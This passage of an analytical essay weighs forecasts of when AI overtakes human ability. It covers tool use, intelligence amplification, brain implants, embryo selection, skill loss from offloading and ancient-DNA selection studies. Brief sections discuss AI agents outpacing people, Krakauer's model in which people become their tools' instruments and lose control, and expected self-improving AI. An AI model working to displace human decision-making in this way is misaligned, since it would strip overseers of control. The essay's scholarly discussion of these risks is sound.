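Their third premise is that AI continues this sequence. Developers train language models on the accumulated record of human communication, and the models appear to reason socially. In an earlier study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning resembles a discussion in which several voices question and correct one another, although nobody had trained them to reason this way. When the researchers strengthened this back-and-forth, the models became more accurate on hard problems.

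From these premises they conclude that the next leap in intelligence will come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, or eventually trillions. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, with no single mind pulling away from everyone else. They call groups of people and agents "centaurs". In these groups, one person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or the arrangement may change several times a day.

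The history fits this view less neatly than some of its proponents suggest. They mention that intelligence in primates rose with the size of social groups, but the research they cite, Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, links group size to the size of the neocortex, which is an improvement in individual brains. Their other examples are better, but people had to take part in every earlier leap because no other minds could use language or keep accounts.

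The evidence about AI also points to societies that don't need people. The debates inside a reasoning model have no human participants. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, hand subtasks to the copies and recombine the results, and they expect most of the minds in the next leap to be non-biological. They make a good case that advanced AI will be organised socially, but a weaker one that this organisation will include people. Their claim that people will stay in the loop is mostly about how governments and companies ought to set things up. They suggest, for example, that a labour department could use its own AI to audit a company's hiring algorithm.

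In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky had also questioned the contrast between one mind and many, saying it matters little whether people imagine an AI as a hundred agents or as one if, from the outside, it behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. A city of AI agents could outpace people as thoroughly as a single machine could.

### When machines use the same tools

The general reply to all three arguments is that tools help whoever can use them. Suppose a machine does half as well as a person when neither has tools. If a new instrument triples the output of both, the machine still does half as well. If it triples only the person's output, the machine does a sixth as well. If it triples the person's output and multiplies the machine's by six, the two do equally well.

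The case for people and tools advancing together requires tools that help people more than they help machines. Paper and the pocket calculator did so for a long time, since no machine could decide what to calculate. Software, databases and the internet increasingly help machines at least as much. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed the test scores of 39 language models and found that scores on different tests became less closely correlated from late 2024. He links the change to models handing parts of their reasoning to tools. The finding is preliminary, because his last group contains only four models, but it suggests that a machine's score may already include help from its tools.

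Some institutions, such as courts, elections and professional licensing, favour people by giving them standing. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. The advantage people get from these arrangements depends on law and on the choices of companies and governments, so a forecaster who relies on it is predicting policy more than cognition.

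Clark holds that the living organism stays at the core of an extended mind, even when some of its thinking happens outside the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and proposes that the internet makes room for "human-extended machine cognition", in which people would extend machines. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, gives the idea a mathematical form. He models the person and the tool as the same kind of system, each with a memory, a set of operations and a policy that sets the goal, and he defines the agent as whichever of them holds the policy. When the goal is uncertain, and the tool matches the person in memory and operations and is better at choosing what to do, it is fastest to let the tool choose, which makes the person the tool's instrument.

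In Krakauer's model, people cannot easily take back control from a tool, because they would have to learn the knowledge stored in it, which may be far more than a person can learn. He derived this from assumptions and has not observed it in a society. But the model describes a case in which "people with their technology" could keep getting more powerful while the people themselves decided less and less.

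### What this means for the crossing date

In principle, an AI can never overtake a person using that AI, because the person can always hand over the whole task. A forecaster who uses this comparison therefore needs a different milestone, such as the date after which the person no longer improves the result, which has already passed in chess.

A less literal version of this view compares the machine with people who have good but imperfect access to it, and whose ability rises more slowly than the machine's. The machine still overtakes them, but later than it would if human ability stayed constant. The wait doubles if people improve half as fast as machines, and a 20-year wait becomes 200 years if they improve nine-tenths as fast. If people and machines improve equally fast, the machine never overtakes them.

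Nobody has a good estimate of how fast people's ability with AI is growing compared with AI itself, but the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor use for slow adoption suggests that ordinary workers' ability may be growing slowly by comparison. They cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which added less than one percentage point to labour productivity. If people take decades to learn to use AI well, most people's ability with it will trail far behind what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their comparison is with trained people who use AI well. That standard is fair for asking what is possible, but few of the people a forecast usually covers meet it.

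The milestone may also move further away as AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor note that artificial general intelligence is often defined as a system that can do all economically valuable tasks. When automation makes a task cheap, people shift to other work, and the list of valuable tasks changes. A fixed list avoids this problem but may not be very informative. The forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its forecasters put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 95 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that definition too weak to show how AI will affect society.

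Narayanan and Kapoor give no date. Asked in 2025 to describe the world in 2027, they said it would look much the same, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complains that this leaves nothing to plan around. Its best guess at their timeline is 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. The project itself expects AI to begin improving itself between 2027 and 2035, which would speed up AI development without waiting for people to learn to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles outside the technology would still limit such a system, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI reaches that point.

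## The view that technology changes the unaided mind

Some writers expect technology to change what people can do unaided, so they reject forecasts that hold that ability constant. Optimists think that computers, implants or genetic selection will make human minds stronger, while pessimists think that minds will weaken as machines take over the work that keeps people in practice.

### Amplifying the intellect

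In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported on a log he had kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as finding information, plotting graphs and instructing an assistant. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. If a computer had done all the clerical work, he would have had nearly seven times as many hours for thought. He was the only person studied, and he hoped he was not typical.

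Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes pairs such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, after "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. One study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

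The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a person and that person's tools as a single system. He called his goal intelligence amplification, a term he traced to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, and said that it "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence". He listed four things that extend inherited capacity: artefacts, language, methods and training. Artefacts are external, but people carry the other three in their heads, so an improvement in any of those three also raises unaided ability.

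Engelbart also suggested that the way people handle symbols on paper or a screen shapes their language and their capacity to think. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and more tiring. He argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records, attempted fewer long calculations and developed different concepts. The demonstration shows only that a heavy pencil makes writing harder, and his wider claims are conjecture. The studies of number words are better evidence for the view that technology changes the unaided mind.

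He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added ability to pursue the next ones. He proposed starting with computer programmers, who could use their improved skills to build better tools for programming. This is two-way coupling between people and their tools, with people still doing the designing.

### Merging with machines

Vinge included direct links between brains and computers, now usually called brain–computer interfaces, among his routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He expected it to be far harder to add a fast channel to the brain's existing ones, and suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the brain could grow around the connection.

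Brain–computer interfaces have since become useful to some patients. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech to a motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, with about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. At roughly ten bits a word, the Stanford system carried about ten bits a second, a tenth of Vinge's figure. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported a system that got more than 97 per cent of words right at about 32 words a minute. Other patients use implants to move a cursor or type. As of 2026, surgeons implant these devices to restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and nobody has shown that one makes a healthy person reason better.

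It is also unclear how much a faster connection would help a healthy person. Sighted people already take in information quickly through their eyes. Licklider needed hours to prepare his graphs and seconds to read them, so a wire into the optic nerve would have saved him only seconds.

Kurzweil expects the technology to go much further. In *The Six Epochs* he predicts that billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, will work alongside neurons from inside the brain's capillaries. The machine part of a person's intelligence would at least double in power every year, while the biological part stayed the same. If the machine part began with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubled yearly, it would match the brain after ten years and supply 99.9 per cent of the total after 20. Kurzweil considers the result still human, because he thinks of people as a species that always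 extends its reach.

An implant does not fit neatly into either unaided or tool-using ability, but it is better counted as a tool. Although it sits inside the head, its owner has not learned to do what it does, and its maker could improve it overnight without the owner practising. On that reading, Kurzweil's merger leaves the unaided mind unchanged and adds a tool that is very hard to remove.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be a safer route to superhuman intelligence than building machines, but he ended up unsure that it was. One of his informal reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to be competitive over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one.

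### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection would change inherited mental capacity. In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), a clinic creates several embryos outside the body and can read their DNA before implanting one. If a test could predict intelligence from DNA, parents could choose the embryo with the highest predicted score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) estimated how much this would raise the children's intelligence.

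Brothers and sisters differ in intelligence partly because each inherits a different mixture of their parents' genes. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predictable differences among one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. (In the whole population, the average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.) The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is then

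gain = 7.5 × *e*(*n*),

where *e*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Embryos tested | *e*(*n*) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

The 11.5 points for ten embryos match the figure from Shulman and Bostrom's simulation, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about seven more points. The calculation assumes that any of the embryos could become a healthy child and that the test captures all of the 7.5-point spread. If the test's predictions correlate at *r* with the embryos' true differences, the gain is multiplied by *r*. A test that explains a quarter of the variation (*r* = 0.5) therefore cuts 11.5 points to less than six.

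Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the ceiling at nine IQ points for the best of ten embryos, using the common genetic variants that most such tests rely on, while *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about six. Companies such as Herasight and Heliospect already sell the service. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives a gain of six to nine points for Herasight's predictor, and *How to Make Superbabies* gives three to seven for Heliospect's. The gains will remain predictions until the children are old enough to take reliable tests.

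For a forecast, the delay matters more than the size of the gain. A child conceived in 2027 will be about 25 in 2053. Suppose that from now on one birth in ten came from the best of ten embryos, with the full 11.5-point gain. People born from now on would then score 1.15 points higher on average. After 50 years, the selected people would be no older than 50, so the average worker between 25 and 65 would score only about 0.7 points higher. The effect on the number of exceptional people would be larger. If the selected children had the usual spread of scores, about 1.3 per cent of them would score above 145, compared with 0.13 per cent of everyone else, which would nearly double the number of people above 145 in each generation. This could matter for science, but only after those people had finished their training.

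Shulman and Bostrom judge in the abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that selection alone may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They thought the effects could be larger if laboratories learned to turn stem cells from selected embryos into eggs and sperm, cross them to make new embryos, and select again. If the eggs and sperm took six months to mature, five rounds would take about two and a half years instead of more than a century. But the children would be less closely related to their parents, and laboratories would need many donors or would have to devote some of the selection to avoiding inbreeding. According to *iterated embryo selection*, the typical forecaster on Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm by 2033. Even if the full procedure worked at once, a child born from it that year would be finishing a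 doctorate around 2060.

### The co-improvement proposal

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, have updated Licklider's idea of a partnership between people and computers for an AI industry whose leading laboratories aim to build systems that improve themselves. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they recommend building AI that does AI research with people and makes those people more capable in the process. They call the intended result "co-superintelligence", meaning that AI helps people develop abilities well beyond their present ones.

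Weston and Foerster's research programme copies what developers did for coding. Developers would write benchmarks that measure how well an AI collaborates with human researchers, then create training data and methods to raise the scores. The collaboration would cover the whole research process, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors and writing up results. People and AI would also develop safety methods together. Weston and Foerster contrast their aim of better research with projects that automate the production of papers.

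They argue that this should be faster and safer than full automation. Important advances, they say, have usually combined new data with new methods, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and the AlexNet neural network, and researchers found these combinations only after many dead ends. A good collaborator would shorten the search. It should also be safer because people could correct the direction at every step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a mistaken idea of what "solving AI" means.

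Weston and Foerster report no experiment, and their claim about speed holds only while people still contribute something that AI lacks. They say there is still time before AI overtakes human AI researchers, but they expect it eventually to far surpass people on every measure of task performance. The partnership they propose between people and AI therefore looks a lot like Licklider's interim, although they want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions.

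The proposal also would not measure whether co-improvement makes the researchers better at research. Its benchmarks would score only the AI's skill at collaborating. A team could produce stronger results every year while its members understood less of them.

### The argument from disuse

The worry that aids to thought weaken the mind is at least as old as Plato. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who presents writing to King Thamus as a remedy for poor memory. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves and stop exercising their memories. He adds that they will seem wise without being so.

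Others have made the same complaint about later inventions. In 1477 the Italian editor Hieronimo Squarciafico, who himself promoted printed books, complained that their abundance made people less studious. In the 1970s teachers and parents worried that pocket calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. In a 2008 magazine essay, the American writer Nicholas Carr asked whether Google was making people stupid and described his own difficulty reading long texts.

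The mechanism is simple. People keep a skill by using it, cognitive offloading removes occasions to use it, and the skill fades. If *S* is the level of the skill and *p* the amount of practice, a minimal model is

d*S*/d*t* = *ap* − *bS*,

where *a* is how much practice builds the skill and *b* is how fast it fades. With steady practice, the skill settles at *ap*/*b*. If a tool takes over four-fifths of the practice, the skill eventually falls to a fifth of its old level, and *b* determines how long that takes. This is too harsh for skills such as swimming, which people keep for decades with hardly any practice, and it ignores how quickly people relearn what they once knew. It also leaves out children who have the tool from the start and may never build the skill at all.

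Engelbart's work suggests why the damage could spread. He described human abilities as a hierarchy in which complex skills draw on simpler ones, so a change at one level can reorganise the others. He was thinking of improvements, such as a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, making it practical to build more complicated arguments. But losses can spread in the same way. Someone who has lost their feel for the size of numbers will miss a misplaced decimal point on a calculator and may also be worse at judging a budget.

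One reply is that people have survived all these inventions, and most readers would not give up writing for an ancient poet's memory. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept much of this reply, saying that offloading has often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work without an overall decline. But they think generative AI is different because earlier tools supported separate functions such as memory or calculation, while AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. If people hand over those tasks too, they may lose the ability to judge whether the answers are good.

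Socrates complains in the *Phaedrus* that a written text, when questioned, can only repeat itself. Readers therefore still have to work out its implications. An AI assistant, however, can answer follow-up questions, so its users can skip the reasoning as well as the remembering.

Gutoreva and colleagues blame "unstructured delegation" more than delegation itself. They want AI systems to justify their answers, show how uncertain they are and draw on a variety of sources, so that people keep practising judgement. Their argument rests on theory and earlier studies of automation, in which people who relied heavily on a machine's recommendations became worse at catching its errors. Trials of AI assistants test more directly whether skills fade.

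### When losing a skill costs nothing

Even if skills do fade, people may be no worse off. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but this has not made their bridges worse. People who lose an unaided skill can still do the task as well with a tool, provided that the tool is reliable and at hand.

How reliable a tool must be depends on what its user still does. Suppose the tool gives the right answer with probability *q*, and the user notices and corrects a wrong answer with probability *c*. The success rate is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*. Suppose also that lack of practice reduces the user's chance of catching an error from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. With a tool that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the success rate falls from 99.98 to 99.92 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. With a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, it falls from 98 to 92 per cent. A user who could once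 do the job alone with 95 per cent success would at first do better with the less reliable tool, but would do worse than that original 95 per cent once the skill had faded.

Calculators are close to the first case. AI systems range between the two depending on the task, and a user who has stopped practising may be unable to tell which case applies. The reliability of AI systems also keeps changing. A skill worth keeping to check one year's system may be useless for checking the next year's, but people who let it go too early are worse off in the meantime.

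### What happens to the gap

For Licklider and Engelbart, the important comparison is between machines working alone and people working with machines. They expected people with computers to stay ahead for a while, though Licklider thought machines would probably surpass them eventually. Embryo selection would raise unaided human ability, but too little and too late to change most forecasts. Kurzweil expects people with implants to keep up because most of their thinking will take place in machines, and he expects people who decline implants to fall further and further behind.

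The pessimists expect unaided human ability to fall. Machines would then pass it sooner, even if they improved no faster. With the steady growth rates used earlier, a machine that would take 20 years to catch up with people of constant ability would take about 18 if unaided ability fell a tenth as fast as machine ability rose. Test results would also become harder to interpret, since a machine's lead could grow simply because the people in the comparison had got worse.

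Both sides could be right about the same people, as the calculator example suggests. Suppose unaided ability falls at that rate, ability with tools rises half as fast as machine ability, and both start with the same lead over machines. Machines would then pass people without tools after about 18 years and people with tools after 40.

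## Whether human genes respond to technology, and how fast

New tools and practices can change inherited capacity even without embryo selection, by altering which genes natural selection favours. This gene–culture coevolution has certainly changed human digestion. It may also have changed human minds, but the evidence is weaker because thinking leaves few traces in bones and artefacts, and geneticists disagree about what their scores for mental traits measure. The speed of genetic change also matters for forecasts.

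### Milk digestion, the clear case

Infants digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make far less lactase after early childhood, so drinking a lot of milk as adults may give them cramps and diarrhoea. People with certain variants near the lactase gene keep making the enzyme all their lives. About a third of the world's adults can digest milk for this reason.

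Herding made these variants useful. Traces of fat in pottery show that people in what is now Turkey were keeping milk in pots around 9,000 years ago. Children learned herding from their parents, so milk remained a food for hundreds of generations. Adults who could drink it fresh had extra food and fluid in bad years, so more of them survived to have children. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), adds that dairying societies later developed a range of technical and social innovations, so genes and technology influenced each other.

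Comparing societies gives strong evidence that dairying caused the spread of the ability to digest milk as an adult. Hawks notes that there has been no selection for this ability where dairy animals mattered little to the diet. The trait also evolved more than once, through different variants in different populations, which migration alone could hardly explain. But even here the genes changed slowly, and in Europe thousands of years passed between the first use of milk and the time when many adults could digest it.

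Nobody has yet made an equally good case about thinking. To do so, researchers would need a gene variant with a known effect on the mind, a technology that made the variant useful, and evidence that the variant did not spread among people without that technology.

### Culture and the growth of the brain

The best-developed account of how culture might have enlarged the brain is the cultural brain hypothesis, which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues turned into a computer simulation in 2018. The size of each simulated individual's brain determines how much energy it uses and limits how much useful knowledge the individual can hold. Individuals can work things out alone or copy others. Those who know more are more likely to survive, and groups that know more can grow larger. A larger group has more knowledge worth copying, so a bigger brain is more likely to be worth the energy it uses.

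In the simulations, brain size rose along with group size, reliance on copying and the length of childhood, much as it does across primate species. But knowledge and brain size kept driving each other upwards only when individuals copied accurately and were also fairly good at learning alone, the environment richly rewarded knowledge, and a few individuals did not have most of the offspring. These narrow conditions might explain why only the human line went so far. The simulations show that culture could have enlarged the brain, but they are not evidence that it did. The "useful knowledge" in them could be about food or danger as easily as about tools.

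Fossils provide a partial test. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, collected the braincase volumes of 193 fossils between 7.3 million and 10,000 years old, and used a statistical method to identify two dates when the trend changed, about 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. Before the first date, volumes stayed around or below 500 millilitres, only slightly above those of great apes. Later fossils of the human genus, *Homo*, average about 1,010 millilitres in the early and middle period and about 1,440 among Neanderthals and modern humans. Brains therefore grew by roughly half a millilitre every thousand years.

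According to Weber, the oldest simple stone tools are about 3.3 million years old and appear hundreds of thousands of years before any sign that brains were growing. Hand axes, which were harder to make and shaped symmetrically on both sides, appeared 1.8 to 1.7 million years ago, soon after the growth began. We would expect this order if toolmaking gave people with bigger brains an advantage. But a change in diet or climate could have favoured both toolmaking and larger brains. Bruner (2023), in *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System*, also cautions that early humans may not have needed mental skills beyond those of other living primates to use tools.

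In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the distinct steps needed to make stone tools from 57 sites covering 3.3 million years. They compared these with the tools of other primates and the efforts of inexperienced modern stoneworkers, and concluded that toolmakers could manage up to about six steps without know-how built up over generations. The ancient tools took two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, then four to seven until about 600,000 years ago. After that, some took as many as 18.

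This timing fits poorly with the idea that stone tools drove the growth of the brain, because brains had roughly doubled in size before toolmaking became clearly too complicated for one person to work out alone. Perhaps something else drove the earlier growth, or perhaps the knowledge that drove it was about things that rot, such as plant foods and wooden implements. After 600,000 years ago, brains and recipes grew together, as the cultural brain hypothesis would predict. However, any two things that increase over time will appear to be related, even if neither affects the other.

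Erin Hecht and colleagues (2015) taught a handful of volunteers to make Stone Age tools over about two years, and scanned their brains before, during and after the training. Practice changed the nerve fibres linking areas at the front and side of the brain that help control the hands and plan sequences of actions. The changes grew during intensive practice and partly reversed when it eased off. Like the effects of learning to read, these are changes in unaided ability.

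Hecht and colleagues argued that, if better toolmakers left more descendants, the pathways that changed during training are where natural selection is most likely to have acted. That is a sensible guess about where to look, but not evidence that selection happened. Bender also points out that studies that reconstruct ancient thinking this way assume early humans had basically the same cognitive capacities as people today. Such studies therefore can't show that toolmaking changed inherited capacity.

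### Whether brains have shrunk

Some researchers think that technology and complex societies have made human brains smaller. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and estimated that average brain size began to fall about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that once people could store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions as groups, each person could manage with a smaller brain, which uses less energy. They compared humans with ants, because large colonies with a division of labour can go along with smaller brains in some ant species. If they are right, this cognitive offloading has already changed an inherited trait.

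Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalyzed the same skulls in 2022 and found no reduction in brain size at any time since the origin of modern humans. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 from the period around the supposed change. Complex societies also arose at different times in different parts of the world, so a single worldwide date makes little sense as a test. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, and that only the date and the reason are in doubt.

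Villmoare and Grabowski have the better argument about the date, because 23 skulls from several continents can't establish one. It is harder to say whether brain size declined by a smaller amount or more gradually. Weber's fossils stop 10,000 years ago, just before the disputed period. Ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East does cover that period, and it shows no sign of selection on the gene variants that affect brain volume today. That counts against a genetic decline there, though the known variants explain so little of the variation in brain volume that a small decline could go unnoticed.

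Even a real decline in skull size would not show that inherited cognitive capacity had fallen, because smaller bodies or worse childhood nutrition would also make skulls smaller. Among living people, brain volume accounts for only a few per cent of the differences in test scores.

### Genes since the invention of farming

Ancient DNA lets geneticists follow individual variants through time instead of inferring changes from skulls. The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. It covers DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people.

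Migration is the main obstacle to this kind of work. Herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2026, Reich said they contributed 40 to 80 per cent of the DNA of the people who lived there afterwards. This changed how common almost every variant was, whether or not the variant was useful. Akbari and colleagues therefore used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict how common each variant should be among people with a given ancestry. They then tested whether knowing when a person lived improved the prediction. If a variant became more common in many separate places after this correction, natural selection is the likely explanation.

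The study found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 per cent. No earlier study of ancient DNA from the region had found more than 21. But selection in a consistent direction caused only an estimated 2 per cent or so of all changes in the frequency of genetic variants.

Geneticists measure the speed of selection with a selection coefficient, *s*, which is roughly how much faster one version of a gene multiplies in each generation than the alternative. Outside a group of immune genes that Akbari and colleagues treated separately, the typical coefficient was 0.86 per cent. The ratio of the favoured version to the other then doubles in about

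ln 2 / 0.0086 ≈ 80 generations,

or a little over 2,000 years. In a 40-year forecast, a version that started at 13 per cent of all copies would reach about 13.1 per cent.

Geneticists usually can't detect changes on so short a timescale. Reich told Patel about an earlier study of some 30,000 African Americans, in which his team looked for variants that had become more or less common since people of African and European descent mixed in the Americas, and found none. He said this was because selection had had only about five generations to act, so even a strong selection coefficient of 2 per cent would have produced a change of only 10 per cent.

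The ancient DNA suggests that technology speeds up natural selection. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age, which began about 5,000 years ago, when people were living more densely and closer to their animals. Hawks had argued for a similar acceleration in 2007, using the DNA of living people. He attributes it partly to the new foods and diseases that came with farming and partly to population growth of more than a hundredfold, which produced more new mutations. Reich thinks population size mattered less. He told Patel that once there are about a million people, every possible mutation turns up within a few generations.

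Farming plays a part in both explanations, because it fed the larger population and brought people and animals together. But it arrived along with towns, migration and new diseases, and neither Hawks nor Reich has separated the effect of farming from the effects of those other changes. The evidence that farming changed human immunity is good, though circumstantial. Any evidence of a similar change in mental abilities depends on a more questionable kind of measurement.

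### Scores for mental ability

No single gene has much effect on how well people do on intelligence tests. Thousands of variants each make a tiny difference, so geneticists add them up into a polygenic score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the estimated effect of each copy. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of many thousands of living people.

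Akbari and colleagues calculated such scores for ancient people. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. These standard deviations measure the spread of each score among people today, not differences in IQ. Reich told Patel that the intelligence score rose fastest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, and that there was no sign of selection on it in the last 2,000 years. One might expect the opposite if writing, commerce and industry had favoured people who are good at tests.

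The researchers checked whether the signal was real. For height, a simple analysis showed a very large change over time, which disappeared once they corrected for ancestry. They also used estimates of how each variant affects schooling in East Asia, where people have had essentially no connection with the ancient European populations. The variants associated with more schooling there had become more common in Europe, a match that mistakes about European ancestry could not produce. A score based on comparisons within families gave a similar but weaker result that would not have passed the strict threshold the researchers set for their main findings.

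It is much less clear what selection was acting on, because there are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age. Akbari and colleagues compared the cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score and could not tell which one selection had favoured. Many of the same variants are also associated with lower body fat, faster walking and having children later. Reich suggested to Patel that the underlying trait might be something like a tendency to defer gratification, though he described this as "waving my hands". The Broad Institute's press release on the study, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, says the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

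This study does not establish that inherited capacity changed, or that technology caused any change. The dates coincide with bronze tools, denser settlement and early states, but also with plagues and large migrations, and the analysis does not separate these possible causes.

The answer matters little to a forecast, even on a generous calculation. If the score's rise of 0.74 standard deviations meant an equal rise in IQ, the gain would be 11 points in 10,000 years, or about 0.03 points a generation. At the Bronze Age peak, which Reich put at about two standard deviations per 10,000 years, the same conversion gives 0.08 points a generation, or 0.12 points in 40 years. The true conversion is unknown and could be higher or lower. Even if it were ten times as high, the peak rate would raise average IQ by little more than one point in 40 years.

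### How environments get into the scores

Polygenic scores can also reflect the effects of upbringing rather than genes. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, a post by the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev on the blog The Infinitesimal, explains how. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans purely because of diet, and some variants are slightly more common in the north by chance. A study of height across Europe will associate those variants with being taller, and a score built from them will make northerners appear genetically taller.

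Geneticists call this population stratification, and it has misled them before. For years many believed that Europeans had undergone rapid selection for height, until two studies in 2019 showed that stratification explained all or nearly all of the evidence. Gusev also built scores for cognitive performance from one dataset and compared populations' average scores around the world. The ranking changed completely when he switched between ordinary and family-based estimates, or merely changed a technical setting. We therefore can't use polygenic scores to judge whether one population has more inherited ability than another.

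Data from families avoid this problem. A parent has two copies of each gene and passes on one of them at random, so once researchers allow for the parents' genes, a child's genes are unrelated to where the family lives or how rich it is. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) used this approach on 34 traits in 17 groups of people in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*. (A GWAS, or genome-wide association study, is the usual way of estimating the effect of each genetic variant.) They found that the direct effects of people's own genes did not account for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ordinary estimates for height, and 48 per cent for years of schooling.

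The remaining genetic effects on mental ability are real, but estimates of their size differ. In 2022 Howe and colleagues compared 178,086 siblings in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*. According to Tan and colleagues, they attributed 14 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability to common variants when they compared siblings, and 24 per cent with the ordinary method. Tan and colleagues got about 19 per cent with either method.

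Scores are also harder to interpret for ancient people. Most variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to sit near others that do. Hawks warns that this pattern of neighbours varies between populations, including past ones, so a score that works in modern Britain may mean much less for a Bronze Age farmer. The East Asian comparison by Akbari and colleagues addresses part of this worry, but it does not show that the variants affected Bronze Age farmers as they affect people who go to school today.

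### Selection in the last hundred years

Several studies suggest that the schooling score has recently been falling. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) examined the DNA of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score explained less than 4 per cent of the differences in how long people spent in school. They estimated that the decline would lower average IQ by about 0.04 points per decade. They thought the drop in IQ could be around 0.3 points per decade if all the other genetic influences on schooling were declining in proportion.

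David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui (2022) found a similar pattern in Britain. They compared 33 polygenic scores of about 410,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, with the number of children those people had. People with higher scores for education, earnings and health tended to have fewer children, and the link was strongest among poorer people, younger parents and people without a partner. It reversed among older parents, and also when the researchers controlled for age at first child. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui offer an economic explanation. People who could earn high wages lose more income when they spend time raising children, but a high income also makes children easier to afford.

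The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education was linked to number of children in opposite directions for men and women, and cites similar findings from several Nordic countries. If these opposite effects are similar in size, the average genetic change could be close to zero. The paper also describes an American study in which genes linked to schooling were associated with fewer children only among men.

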